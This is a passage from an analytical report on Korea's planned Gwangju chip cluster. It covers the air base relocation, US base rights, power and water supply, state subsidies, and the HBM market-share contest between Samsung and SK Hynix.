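| Usual, more than 36 months to production wafers | Before June 2027 | Wafers after July 2031 |

If the companies wait for the air force to leave in mid-2028, they will have less than two years before June 2030 and will miss that date at any of these speeds. SK Hynix needed two years at Y1 just to reach the first cleanroom. In August, however, the government planned for construction to start when the air force handed over the airfield. Money Today reported this plan alongside the 2029 completion target, which would leave about 18 months to build the first phase.

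The depot land makes the target more plausible. If the ministry designates the first phase early in the second half of 2027 and construction starts within weeks, two fabs could just about be in production by June 2030 at Y1's pace. This assumes builders can work next to an active runway, but cranes tall enough for a fab the height of Y1 may not be acceptable near the flight path. The companies could probably lay foundations while the air force is still there, but they might have to wait until mid-2028 to put up the frames.

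The preparations also have to go much faster than usual. Kim reported that SK chairman Chey Tae-won said on 29 June that the company's cluster in Gyeonggi had taken nine years. Since Y1 needs less than three years of construction, most of that time must have gone on things other than construction. Vice industry minister Moon Shin-hak said in July that securing land at Yongin alone had taken seven to nine years, and that the government wants to cut preparation in the southwest to two or three.

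Samsung's national complex at Yongin is a closer comparison because it went through the same designation process. That process normally takes more than four years, but the ministry finished it in a year and nine months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Semiconductor Industrial Complex to Begin Construction by Late 2026*. For Gwangju the government has allowed between 11 and 17 months. The overall difference is larger:

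- Samsung's Yongin complex became a candidate in March 2023, and its first fab is due to operate in October 2029, six years and seven months later.
- Gwangju became a candidate in July 2026, and its first output is due in June 2030, three years and eleven months later.

The state owns the land, which is a good reason to expect some of this time saving, because compensation disputes have been a large part of the trouble at Yongin. State ownership won't speed up construction, though, and Samsung's own date at Yongin is already very hard to meet.

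President Lee's single five-year term also ends in June 2030. Industry officials told Nam that the schedule works only if every step goes to plan, and that the government should be more flexible about its political timetable.

### US rights at the base

Gwangju is one of five "collocated operating bases" in South Korea, which are Korean bases that US aircraft can use in an emergency. No American combat units are stationed there in peacetime, and only about ten US personnel are on the site. However, *Gwangju Air Base transfer deadline weakens Korea's hand with US* (Park, 2026) cites a government official who said the base would be a critical entry point for US aircraft if a war put Seoul's airfields out of use.

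South Korea gave US forces the use of part of the base under the status-of-forces agreement, the treaty that governs American troops in the country. It needs that land back before it can build there. According to 권, Yoon Young-dae, who advises the city of Daegu on moving military facilities, told a seminar at the National Assembly on 15 September that US forces use about 520,000 pyeong (1.7 million square metres), either alone or jointly. That is about a fifth of the planned complex.

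Returned land then needs a soil survey and a clean-up. Yoon said the clean-up took at least four to five years at former US bases around Uijeongbu and Dongducheon, north of Seoul. If Gwangju took as long, counting from mid-2028, the American part wouldn't be ready until 2032 or 2033. Gwangju could be quicker because the US presence there is so small, though airfields often have fuel in the soil regardless of who used them. A long clean-up could affect the 2030 target only if some of the American areas lie inside the first-phase land; otherwise, it would delay later fabs.

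Earlier returns of US military sites to South Korea have been slow. On 5 August, five days before he set the deadline for Gwangju, the president complained that these returns were badly behind schedule, even though South Korea had spent more than 10 trillion won on a new base for US forces at Pyeongtaek. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) quotes him as calling the delay "unreasonable by any common standard".

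The official who spoke to Park also thought that announcing a deadline before the talks had finished weakened South Korea's negotiating position. That seems right, since the Americans now know how much a delay would hurt the Korean side. But the deadline can't have been a complete surprise to them, because the same official said the two countries had been discussing consolidating five air bases for the past five years.

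US Forces Korea declined to comment on the policy. A spokesperson for the Seventh Air Force, which commands US air units in South Korea, said it has "important military interests at Gwangju Air Base" and would keep working closely with the Korean air force (Park 2026, *Gwangju Airport semiconductor hub plan risks new Korea-US friction*). The spokesperson did not reject the plan, but the statement suggests that the Americans will want something equivalent elsewhere.

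### The risk of a gap in air defence

Gwangju's units would work from borrowed bases for about four and a half years, from mid-2028 to the end of 2032. Kim Jae-beom of Yonsei University's aerospace strategy institute said at the September seminar that he did not oppose the policy, but asked who would take responsibility if the compressed schedule led to a security failure. Lim Chul-kyun of the Korea Research Institute for Strategy argued that the move should be judged by how much of Gwangju's present capability the air force can reproduce at other bases, rather than by what it has moved by a given year.

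The trainer jets illustrate Lim's point. New facilities at Gwangju for the air force's TA-50 Block 2 trainers cost about 47 billion won, and the government is considering building replacements at Seosan within two years, according to Financial News (2026). Work on the Gwangju facilities began in 2019, and they came into use in July 2026. The cost is trivial next to 800 trillion won, but the time is significant because the facilities the jets need may take years to build, even though the jets themselves can fly to Seosan in under an hour.

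Security analyst Yang Uk, of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, doesn't rank Gwangju among the country's most critical bases. But he objects to moving it before a replacement is ready, because North Korea's military planning has long emphasized attacks on air bases, which makes every operational base valuable. He also suspects that Gwangju was chosen to keep political support in the region.

The government has answered some of these objections. Kang Hoon-sik said the move would not leave a security vacuum. Policy chief Kim Yong-beom said in July that consultations with Washington had begun, led by the Office of National Security. In August the defence ministry promised to minimise the effect on readiness and to coordinate the return of land with the US. The government also wants to start work at Muan at the same time as the temporary move, so that units spend less time away from a permanent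 base.

These are mostly promises about how the government will manage the move. The defence ministry said it would "actively review and advance" a plan for the temporary relocation, but did not say it had one. In November, Kim Jung-kwan expected the overall outline to become clear around the end of 2026 or in 2027. At the seminar, Shin Da-wit of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses distinguished between whether a policy goal is necessary and whether its schedule is feasible.

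### Muan's consent

The permanent move has been stalled for more than ten years because nearby municipalities didn't want a military airfield. In December 2025 the government, Gwangju, South Jeolla Province and Muan agreed to move the city's military and civilian airports together, and Muan became the preliminary site in April 2026. Its governor, Kim San, still demanded that the civilian airport move first and that the county receive more than 1 trillion won in support. After the June announcement, the county promised full cooperation.

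In July, Nam expected a local referendum around October, and the regional government hoped to have a final site by the end of the year, according to Yonhap's *Relocation of Gwangju military airport speeds up for chip cluster* (2026). In mid-November, 전자신문's *[지방시대 新성장엔진]〈3〉중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'…메가프로젝트 이행 속도 갈린다* (2026) still described the base's relocation as the biggest uncertainty in the southwest.

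Gwangju wants one contractor to design and build the new base. 서 (2026) reported in *Gwangju military airport relocation to pursue turnkey method to cut construction time* that the city expected this to save three to four years. If the 2032 date already includes that saving, there is little room to shorten the schedule further.

A delay at Muan wouldn't necessarily postpone the first chips, because the temporary move is meant to free the site anyway. But a delay would keep the air force's units scattered for longer. It could also make the US side and the Korean air force less willing to leave Gwangju, if they doubted that the new base would be built.

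### The entry agreements

On 30 June, Samsung, SK and the packaging company Amkor signed a general memorandum about the southwest with five ministries in Gwangju (안, 2026, *삼성·SK, 서남권 896조원 투자…정부·기업 MOU 체결*). It is the only document the companies have signed about the region so far. An entry agreement will come next and set out roughly how much land each chipmaker gets and which infrastructure it will use.

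SK Hynix's agreement is behind schedule. The local government planned to sign it in October. Chey inspected the air base and the depot land on 9 October. On 30 November Nam reported that both chipmakers would sign "in the coming weeks", along with the land ministry and the state developer LH. As of 5 December there was no news of a signing.

The agreements will not be binding, and an industry official told Nam that they were unlikely to include detailed construction schedules or production capacity. Nam suggests that the companies would still find it hard to back out, because a ministry and a state corporation will also have signed. That is probably true of abandoning the site, but starting late would be much easier, since a company could keep its half of the land for years without breaking an agreement that contains no dates.

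Kim Jung-kwan told parliament that none of the companies had shown any wish to withdraw and that they wanted to move as fast as possible. In August, when the chipmakers signed power supply agreements for the site, Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan said preparations in the southwest would happen considerably sooner. Someone in the chip industry was more cautious after the September seminar, telling 권 that companies could decide when and how much to invest only once the plans for power and water were more definite.

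### A timetable without a fab budget

Neither company had approved any money for a southwestern fab by early December. The 54.3 trillion won that SK Hynix's board approved in August was for Yongin and Cheongju, and Samsung's June disclosure gave no date for a board resolution. In late July, each company's investment, construction dates and fab locations in Gwangju were still open to negotiation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Executives Visit Gwangju Military Airport Site*. By November the locations were close to settled, but neither company had a schedule or budget.

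The official timetable is good evidence of what the government intends to do where it has control, such as designating the complex and moving the air force, and outsiders can check those steps as they fall due. It is weaker evidence of when fabs will be finished and start production, because only the companies can authorise the necessary spending. Even if the government has the land ready in 2028, there may be no fab on it in 2030.

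SK Hynix's board approved M17 six months before the planned start of construction and Y2 eleven months before. To produce wafers at a southwestern fab in June 2030 at Y1's pace, the company would have to start building by October 2027, so its board would normally approve the fab between November 2026 and April 2027. A board can move faster, but if neither company has approved a southwestern fab by the autumn of 2027, it will be too late to meet the June 2030 date, even if the air force leaves on time.

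## Power, water, workers and state support in the southwest

The government expects the four Gwangju fabs to need 6.3 gigawatts of electricity and 650,000 tonnes of water a day. Climate minister Kim Sung-hwan, whose ministry also runs energy policy, promised at the June briefing to supply both, as 이 (2026) reported in *기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"*. The electricity equals the output of about four and a half large nuclear reactors, and the water equals the daily use of about 2.12 million people, according to 이 and 임 (2026) in *'서남권 반도체' 재생에너지로는 전력 한계… 인재확보도 관건*.

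The ministry also estimated that the ten fabs at Yongin would need 15 gigawatts of power and 1.5 million tonnes of water a day. That is 1.5 gigawatts and 150,000 tonnes per fab, compared with about 1.6 gigawatts and 162,500 tonnes at Gwangju. The two estimates are close, but planners probably used the same rule of thumb for both, since neither company has decided what the southwestern fabs will make.

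### Why a fab can't pause

A fab runs day and night, and needs nearly as much power at three in the morning as at noon. Each wafer spends weeks or months going through hundreds of steps, many of them in a vacuum or at a tightly controlled temperature. The cleanroom's fans and coolers also have to keep running. Even a brief dip in voltage can stop the machines and ruin the wafers inside.

Fabs use most of their water to rinse wafers between steps. Ordinary water contains salts, particles and bacteria that would leave residue on the circuits, so fabs use ultrapure water, which has almost no impurities. River water needs heavy treatment before fabs can use it, as 서울신문's *버려지는 물 모으면 하루 100만t 확보…반도체용 ‘초순수’ 정비 시스템 필수적* (2026) explained, so Gwangju needs a purification plant as well as a water source.

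Bae and Yang (2026), in *Experts say Honam semiconductor cluster needs concrete plan*, put the need at about 200,000 tonnes of ultrapure water per fab, or 800,000 for four. The official figure of 650,000 tonnes may be lower because a fab that recycles water draws less from outside than its machines consume. The ministry said its figure included suppliers on the site, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, ‘호남 반도체 산단’ 용수 확보 세부방안 공개…“동복댐 30만톤·장흥댐 10만톤 등 확보*, but 이 and 임 expected suppliers and new residents to add to it.

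### The power balance

On paper, the southwest has plenty of electricity. Bae and Yang put its generating capacity at 23.3 gigawatts and its demand at 5 gigawatts. Kim Sung-hwan argued that the region had been sending its nuclear, solar and wind power to Seoul because it lacked local customers, and could now use that power itself. In July, officials told Nam that renewables and the Hanbit nuclear plant, on the coast northwest of Gwangju, could meet all of the fabs' demand.

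Engineers object that capacity measures what a plant can produce at its best. Yoo Seung-hoon, an energy professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, told Bae and Yang that planners count solar at only about 15% of its capacity. At that rate, supplying the four fabs would take 42 gigawatts of panels, nearly twice the combined capacity of all the region's power plants. Yoo also warned that solar output can fail for two or three days in a row during the rainy season. Covering the first 3 gigawatts of fab demand for two days would take 144 gigawatt-hours of storage, but grid batteries usually supply power for only a few hours.

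Hanbit runs day and night, but it is losing capacity. Unit 1 reached the end of its design life in late 2025 and has shut down, and Unit 2 was due to stop in September 2026. The other four units, of about 1 gigawatt each, reach the end of their design lives starting in 2034.

| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity in the southwest, all kinds | 23.3 |
| Present demand | 5 |
| Four fabs | 6.3 |
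| Demand with the fabs | 11.3 |
| Hanbit's four remaining reactors | About 4 |
| Left to find on a dark, still night | About 7 |

The last row is a little high, because the region's other customers use less at night. Gas plants, batteries and other regions would have to supply the rest. South Korea has a single national grid, so Gwangju doesn't need to generate all its own electricity, but it needs lines to bring in power from elsewhere. Bae and Yang reported that the Korea Power Exchange, which runs the electricity market, expects 12 of the region's 13 high-voltage (345-kilovolt) lines to reach their limits between 2026 and 2030.

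Officials are right that a big customer in Gwangju would ease the load on those lines by day, when it could use solar power that would otherwise have to travel north. At night it would need power from elsewhere. Yoo wants a new east-west connection to the nuclear plants on the southeast coast, along with gas plants, large-scale storage and continued operation at Hanbit. Local opinion is against extending Hanbit's life, and solar and wind developers are waiting for it to close so they can use its grid capacity.

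New reactors will come too late for the first fabs. The Korea Times' *Chip fabs, AI data centers put Korea's nuclear policy back in focus* (2026) reports that building one takes at least seven to eight years on an accelerated schedule, excluding permitting and site selection. Construction begun in mid-2026 would have finished in 2033 at the earliest. Vice industry minister Moon Shin-hak said the government could rely at first on renewables, gas and storage, and add nuclear power later. His position is close to what the engineers recommend because it includes gas and storage.

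The data centres strain the power supply more than the fabs do. The Korea Times reported that the southwestern cluster and AI data centres together need about 24.7 gigawatts beyond existing plans. If the fabs account for 6.3 of that, the data centres need about 18, or three times as much. Kim Sung-hwan later put the extra national demand from AI and chip fabs at 25 to 30 gigawatts, according to The Next Web's *South Korea’s AI boom could need 20 new nuclear reactors’ worth*. The fabs could end up competing with the plan's data centres for gas plants and power lines.

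### The August power agreements

On 12 August Samsung and SK Hynix signed power supply agreements with Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-run utility that buys electricity from generators and runs most of the grid. The climate ministry and the local government also signed, according to iNews24. The first phase covers about 3 gigawatts, just about enough for two fabs by the official estimate.

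| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 3 GW | About 3 GW more |
| Date | From 2029 | Not stated |
| Line | A branch from an existing line, Sinjangseong to Singwangju | At least one more 345-kilovolt route |
| Substation | One inside the complex | At least one more |
| Status | Signed in August | KEPCO aims to sign by the end of 2026 |

KEPCO outlined the second phase to parliament in October, as 이 (2026) reported in *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년*. On 30 November, Nam still mentioned only the August agreements.

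Under the first phase, KEPCO is to build the equipment, the companies are to share the cost and use the power, and the local government is to speed up permits. That is more specific than anything else the companies have signed for the southwest. But as 황 (2026) pointed out in *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*, an agreement does not guarantee delivery. Completion dates can move with permits and the fabs' construction, and KEPCO plans to adjust its schedule to the companies'. The companies want firmer plans for power and water before they invest, so each side is partly waiting for the other.

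The choice of route should help, because a branch from a nearby line is a much smaller job than a new line across the country. For the second phase, KEPCO is likely to look first at land along national roads and rivers, where it would deal with fewer private owners.

### Who pays for the grid

Jo (2026) reports in *Why Kepco wants five years of chipmakers' power bills upfront* that KEPCO needs roughly 100 trillion won to expand the national grid and already owes 210.7 trillion. Much of the debt dates from 2022, when fuel prices soared and the government held electricity rates down. KEPCO's sales covered about 65% of its supply costs that year and about 78% in 2025. It pays 11.5 billion won a day in interest, or more than 4 trillion a year.

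Kepco asked Samsung to pay about 20 trillion won of electricity bills in advance and SK Hynix about 5 trillion, roughly five years' worth at 2025 levels. It would have spent the money mainly on the grid. Both companies refused in September. *Samsung, SK hynix reject Kepco’s W25tr power-bill proposal* (Jie, 2026) reports that they found it hard to justify committing so much cash when the longer-term chip cycle was uncertain.

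Samsung and SK Hynix may still intend to build even though they refused to prepay KEPCO 25 trillion won, which is under 1% of what they have pledged for chips in South Korea. The prepayment was in effect a loan to KEPCO at a rate somewhat above that of two-year government bonds, and a company can turn down a mediocre loan without doubting its own plans. The refusal is better evidence that neither company will commit money on the assumption that the boom will last five more years.

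Lee (2026) argues in *Samsung, SK Hynix rejection exposes South Korea’s chip-grid financing problem* that South Korea has committed to power-hungry clusters without settling who bears the risk of building the grid ahead of them. If KEPCO builds for 6 gigawatts and the companies stop at one fab, KEPCO is left with lines that earn too little. The temporary rule that lets KEPCO issue bonds worth up to five times its capital and reserves expires at the end of 2027, more than a year before the first power is due at Gwangju.

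### Water on paper

The day after the briefing, the climate ministry published a list of water sources that adds up to exactly 650,000 tonnes a day. 김 (2026) noted in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* that the list included no construction plans for the dams or pipes.

| Source | Tonnes a day | Where the water would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Dongbok Dam | 300,000 | Mostly extra storage |
| Juam and Jangheung dams | 150,000 | Spare supply |
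| Boseong River Dam | 100,000 | Water now used for hydropower |
| Naju Dam | 100,000 | Water now used mainly by farms |

The ministry said it could find about 1.06 million tonnes a day in total, which would leave a comfortable margin. Presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom also pointed to water rights that holders don't use. Users in South Jeolla took 834 million tonnes of river water a year from 2015 to 2019, or 29% of the permitted 2.84 billion, according to National Assembly Research Service figures cited in *Top ministers pledge full support for Honam semiconductor cluster* (Bae, 2026).

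The unused rights come to about 5.5 million tonnes a day, more than the 3.37 million that the region's seven dams can supply for all purposes, according to Kim Sung-hwan's figures. The permits are therefore a poor guide to how much water there is. Cancelling the unused rights would make it legally easier to give water to the fabs, but it wouldn't add water to the reservoirs in a dry year.

Dry years are the main worry. During the drought of 2022 and 2023, Dongbok and Juam fell below 20% of capacity, according to a Financial News editorial. The Asia Business Daily's *Reservoir Level at 30%"... Severe Drought at Dongbok Dam* reported that, when Dongbok was at 30%, Gwangju and a state geology institute planned to drill a very large well there. According to the ministry's own data, the region's two river basins, the Yeongsan and the Seomjin, are likely to be short of water by 2030. In September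 the National Assembly Research Service questioned whether the chosen dams could supply the fabs reliably and called on the government to settle the conflict over water between the two basins. An average daily surplus doesn't resolve these concerns, because fabs must run all year and farms need water most when it is scarcest.

Money Today reported that in August the ministry decided to go ahead with five new dams, partly because of the fabs. Together the dams would hold 130 million tonnes of water, enough to supply the complex for 200 days if they were full and served nobody else. But they are also meant for flood control and other users, and dams take years to build.

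### Dongbok Dam

Dongbok matters most because it is supposed to provide 46% of the water. Gwangju owns the dam, and in July the central government was considering taking it over to raise the wall sooner. In August the government exempted both the work on the wall and a new pipeline from the preliminary feasibility study that large public projects normally need, according to Edaily.

By October, safety problems with the plan to raise the dam wall had led the ministry to consider building a new concrete dam 400 to 500 metres downstream, according to 서울신문's *호남 반도체 클러스터 물공급 동복댐, ‘안전 고려’ 3000억원 추가 투입* (2026). That would add 300 billion won, bringing the total to over 800 billion. The added cost is small compared with that of a fab, but the ministry was reconsidering the basic design of its largest water source about two years before water was due on site. This also supports the case for feasibility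 studies, which are partly meant to catch such problems before a government commits to a project.

Without Dongbok's share, the listed sources add up to 350,000 tonnes a day. Two fabs would need 325,000 tonnes at the official rate, so the first phase could probably start without the new dam in a normal year. At Bae and Yang's figure of 200,000 tonnes per fab, the two would need 400,000, and the first phase couldn't start without the dam. The third and fourth fabs need Dongbok or a substitute at either rate.

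Kim Sung-hwan has set aside two substitutes, piping water in from other regions and desalinating seawater. Bae notes that desalination takes about 3.6 kilowatt-hours per tonne, six to twelve times as much energy as ordinary treatment, and calls it a poor fit for a complex that already uses so much power. But desalinating all 650,000 tonnes would take just under 100 megawatts, or about 1.5% of the fabs' own demand, which is too little to support that objection. Cost, brine disposal and distance from the sea may be better reasons to avoid desalination, but it looks like a reasonable backup for a drought.

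### Engineers and their families

Any estimate of how many people the four fabs will employ would be a guess until the companies decide what to make there and how large to build. The construction workforce is easier to estimate because Y1 and P5 have each needed up to 20,000 workers a day. Two fabs built at the same time in Gwangju could need 40,000, while the same builders are busy at Yongin and Pyeongtaek.

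Korean employers talk of a "talent southern boundary", meaning that the best-qualified workers avoid jobs south of greater Seoul. SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said at the June briefing that schooling worried him more than housing or culture, because many young staff would move south along with the company's suppliers. If he is right, high salaries may not be enough to attract engineers, and good schools take longer to establish than a fab takes to build.

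Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan named the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, Chonnam National University and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology as local sources of talent. They can help in the long run, but a student who starts a four-year degree in March 2027 will graduate in early 2031, after the first chips are due. The first fabs will therefore depend on experienced staff from Icheon, Pyeongtaek and the other existing sites, which will be expanding too.

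Suppliers pose a similar problem. The firms that service the machines and deliver chemicals are clustered around Seoul, and industry officials told 이 and 임 that building a comparable network in the southwest would take a long time. If only one fab opens at first, many suppliers might reasonably send crews down by train and wait to see whether a second follows.

### What the state pays and what it waives

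The government plans to spend 6 trillion won on the southwestern cluster over four years, 박 reported in November. That is less than 1% of the 800 trillion won the companies have pledged for the fabs. *Seoul Bets Big*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, also lists 30 trillion won over 15 years for the whole chain from chip design to packaging. This is probably the same 30 trillion won that Samil PwC listed as research on next-generation chips, and it isn't reserved for Gwangju.

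Tax credits could be worth far more. Under a 2025 change in the law, large companies can deduct 20% of their investment in chipmaking facilities from their tax bills. If that rate lasted and applied to the full 800 trillion won, the state would give up 160 trillion won in revenue. The actual figure would be lower because some spending won't qualify and companies need taxable profits to use the credit. The credit also applies at Yongin, so it encourages the companies to build in South Korea but not specifically in the southwest.

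| Item | Trillion won | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four fabs | 800 | Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Support for the southwestern cluster | 6 over four years | State |
| Chip design, manufacturing and packaging, nationwide | 30 over 15 years | State |
| New dam at Dongbok | Over 0.8 | State |
| First-phase power supply | Not published | KEPCO and the companies, perhaps with state help |
| Tax credit on the fabs | At most 160 | State, as lost revenue |

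The state rows may overlap, because the 6 trillion won could include the dam or part of the power supply. The public and private sectors will split the cost of the first phase of the power supply according to use, and the government is considering paying part of the companies' share under the Special Act on Semiconductors.

Some of the state support is hard to value. Policy loans are cheap credit from state banks. They cost the state the interest it forgoes and the risk of default, so the subsidy is smaller than the loan. Kim Sung-hwan also wants electricity prices to vary by region, which should favour places that generate more power than they use. That could lower a fab's running costs in Gwangju for decades, though the southwest would have much less surplus power once the fabs were running.

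Faster permits cost the state little but may be the most valuable form of support for the companies, because a fab that opens a year late can miss the peak in chip prices. Exemptions such as the one for Dongbok shift some of the risk of a hurried design to the public. American trade officials also count the permits and utilities as state support, and this complaint is part of the dispute over excess capacity.

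### The head start at Yongin

The companies signed their first power agreement for Gwangju in August. That month, the first phase of the power and water supply that Y2 needs at SK Hynix's Yongin site was 99% complete. SK Hynix had signed power agreements for Yongin in 2021 and 2024, which together cover 6 gigawatts. Samsung has agreements for 6 of the 9 gigawatts it needs at its Yongin complex and expects to sign for the rest in 2027.

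SK Hynix's site therefore took about five years to go from the first agreement to a nearly finished power supply. The same pace at Gwangju would bring the first power in 2031, a year after the government wants the site to produce chips. Gwangju could well be quicker, because its first line is a short branch and SK Hynix did not need Yongin's full supply until Y1 was close to opening. But if SK Hynix has to choose where to build its next fab after Y2, Yongin already has power agreements, pipes and staff nearby, as well as two plots awaiting board approval.

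## Who is winning the HBM race, and what the fabs change

SK Hynix led the HBM market comfortably until the spring of 2026. Samsung has since closed most of the gap, and estimates for the third quarter differ on which company is ahead. The shift depended on how well the existing lines worked and how soon customers approved the products. The fabs that the companies pledged in June played no part, since none has made a chip yet.

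### Market shares to the middle of 2026

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates each maker's share of HBM revenue every quarter. The figures below come from Jie (2026), *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, and 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | About 21% (the remainder) |
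| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung's share rose to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, slipped to 21% over the next two quarters, and then rose 12 points in a single quarter.

EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) points out that the latest shares add up to 101%, and that the figures don't show why the shares changed. The extra point is presumably due to rounding. The missing explanation matters more because these are shares of revenue, and a company can gain share by shipping more stacks or by shipping the same number of a newer, more expensive kind.

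Samsung and SK Hynix don't publish their HBM revenue, so outsiders have to estimate it. Those estimates differ much more than the ones for DRAM as a whole, about which the companies disclose far more. For the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint gave Samsung 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese maker CXMT 9%, as 권 reported in *삼성전자 D램 시장 점유율 '38%'…1위 수성* (2026). TrendForce's figures for the three largest were nearly the same, at 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

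### Bernstein's estimate from export data

In October the American brokerage Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current HBM boom, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, which break down HBM exports by the region that produced them. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, and SK Hynix produces its own in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. An analyst can therefore treat South Chungcheong's exports as Samsung's and the other two regions' exports as SK Hynix's, then convert the totals into revenue. The advantage of this method is that it starts from goods that have left the country.

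It can also go wrong in several ways, including timing. A company records a sale when the customer takes ownership, which may not be the day the goods leave South Korea. Exports from SK Hynix's regions almost doubled between August and September, the last month of the quarter, so a lag of a week or two can move a large sum into the next quarter.

Malaysia took 22% of September's HBM exports, and Bernstein thinks much of that came from SK Hynix. Malaysia has many packaging and testing plants, so some of those stacks may have been sent there for further work rather than to a final buyer. Their declared customs value may therefore differ from the eventual price.

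The oddest figure is the value per kilogram, which in September was about four times as high for Samsung's HBM exports as for SK Hynix's. Bernstein read this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive. HBM4 costs more than the previous generation, HBM3E, but surely not four times as much, and 권 warns against reading the figure as a price difference. A likelier explanation is that the two regions' exports include different things, such as other products or heavier packing materials. In that case the dollar totals may be wrong too, and the error could favour either company.

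### Three readings of the third quarter

Bernstein also gave growth rates of 33% over the previous quarter for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix, which imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Samsung was therefore only about 5% behind in Bernstein's figures for that quarter, while Counterpoint gave SK Hynix one and a half times Samsung's revenue. Because the two firms' estimates differ this much, comparing Counterpoint's second quarter with Bernstein's third does not show that Samsung made up 17 points in three months.

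Counterpoint had apparently not published third-quarter HBM shares by early December. The closest thing to an official figure came from Samsung's earnings call on 29 October. In July, Samsung had said its HBM share could approach its share of all DRAM in the second half of the year. In October it said it seemed to have reached that target already, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. That would put its HBM share at about 38%.

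The table converts each of these readings into market shares, on the assumption that Micron kept its 18%.

| Basis for the third quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's revenue estimates | 38% | 44% |
| Counterpoint's second-quarter shares, with Bernstein's growth rates | 46% | 36% |
| Samsung's statement that its HBM share matches its DRAM share | 44% | 38% |

SK Hynix probably kept a narrow lead in the third quarter, judging by Samsung's own statement. A 38% share would have been the largest only if Micron had about a quarter of the market. Samsung may have far exceeded its target, but it would probably have told its investors if it had just taken the lead.

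Either company could lead in the fourth quarter. Some of SK Hynix's strong September shipments may count toward its fourth-quarter sales, and it expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue. It also expects to ship around 25% more total DRAM than in the third quarter (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Samsung forecast growth of 15% to 20% (黄, 2026, *三星电子财报会实录*).

The Swiss bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41% of the HBM market in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, measured in bits. SK Hynix could still earn more if it sold a more expensive mix of chips. Estimates for a quarter that has already ended differ by much more than two points, so the forecast is best read as a tie.

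### Why Samsung caught up

Samsung took a technical risk with HBM4 by using its newest DRAM process, 1c, while its rivals started with 1b, which they already used for HBM3E. A finer process fits more memory into the same area and helps with speed and power use, but a new process usually yields fewer good chips at first. Samsung also makes the base die on the 4-nanometre line of its own contract chipmaking business. On the October call, Samsung said this die's yield was the best the business had achieved so early in production.

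According to 박, Samsung's HBM4 runs reliably at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection and can reach 13, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for HBM3E. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, so at 11.7 gigabits it delivers about 3 terabytes a second. Samsung began commercial shipments in February.

The risk seems to have paid off. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60% in February to nearly 80% by August, according to unnamed sources in a Seoul Economic Daily report relayed by TrendForce. At that yield, the same wafers produce about a third more working product. On a line that processes 60,000 wafers a month, the improvement would be equivalent to adding about 20,000 wafers a month, the same capacity as SK Hynix's first batch of machine orders for Y1.

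The yield figures need some caution because it isn't clear whether they count good dies, good stacks or both. SK Hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and it had raised its target, 권 and 박 reported. It also claimed to be among the best in the industry at both the wafer and packaging stages, but gave no percentage to compare with Samsung's.

HBM4 explains only part of Samsung's progress. In the third quarter, Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled and reached about 60% of its HBM sales. Given Bernstein's growth rate, this means HBM4 made up at most 27% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the second quarter, or about 9 of its 33 points of market share. Samsung gained 12 points that quarter, so at least 3 must have come from older products that don't use 1c. By then, Samsung had won HBM orders from major AI chip customers that it had struggled to supply in early 2025.

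### How approval held SK Hynix back

A company such as Nvidia places large orders for a new generation of HBM only after samples pass its tests, both on their own and alongside its processors. The industry calls this process qualification. If a stack fails, the maker may have to change the design and run new wafers, which takes months.

In September 2025, SK Hynix finished preparing to mass-produce HBM4, and it planned to start shipping by the end of that year, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). TrendForce expected the company to remain the leading supplier in the early phase of HBM4 production.

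By June 2026, however, TrendForce was reporting that SK Hynix had run into trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK Hynix's finance chief said on the October call that volume production and shipments of HBM4 had formally begun in the third quarter, according to 董. The company therefore took most of a year to go from a production line it considered ready to volume sales.

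Nvidia also affected the HBM4 contest by pushing back production of its Rubin processor, which uses HBM4. 권 mentions the delay as a factor but gives no new dates. The harm to SK Hynix was probably limited, because Nvidia's previous processor, Blackwell, uses HBM3E, in which SK Hynix is strongest. A later Rubin prolongs demand for HBM3E and gives SK Hynix more time to fix its HBM4. The delay may explain why some of SK Hynix's HBM4 sales came late, but it doesn't explain Samsung's gain well, since Samsung tripled its HBM4 revenue despite the delay.

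A change in Nvidia's requirements could matter more. 董 relays press reports that Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4 and will accept some eight-layer stacks in place of twelve-layer ones, to ease the shortage. If so, Samsung's extra speed is worth less than it was in February, because slower stacks can now qualify.

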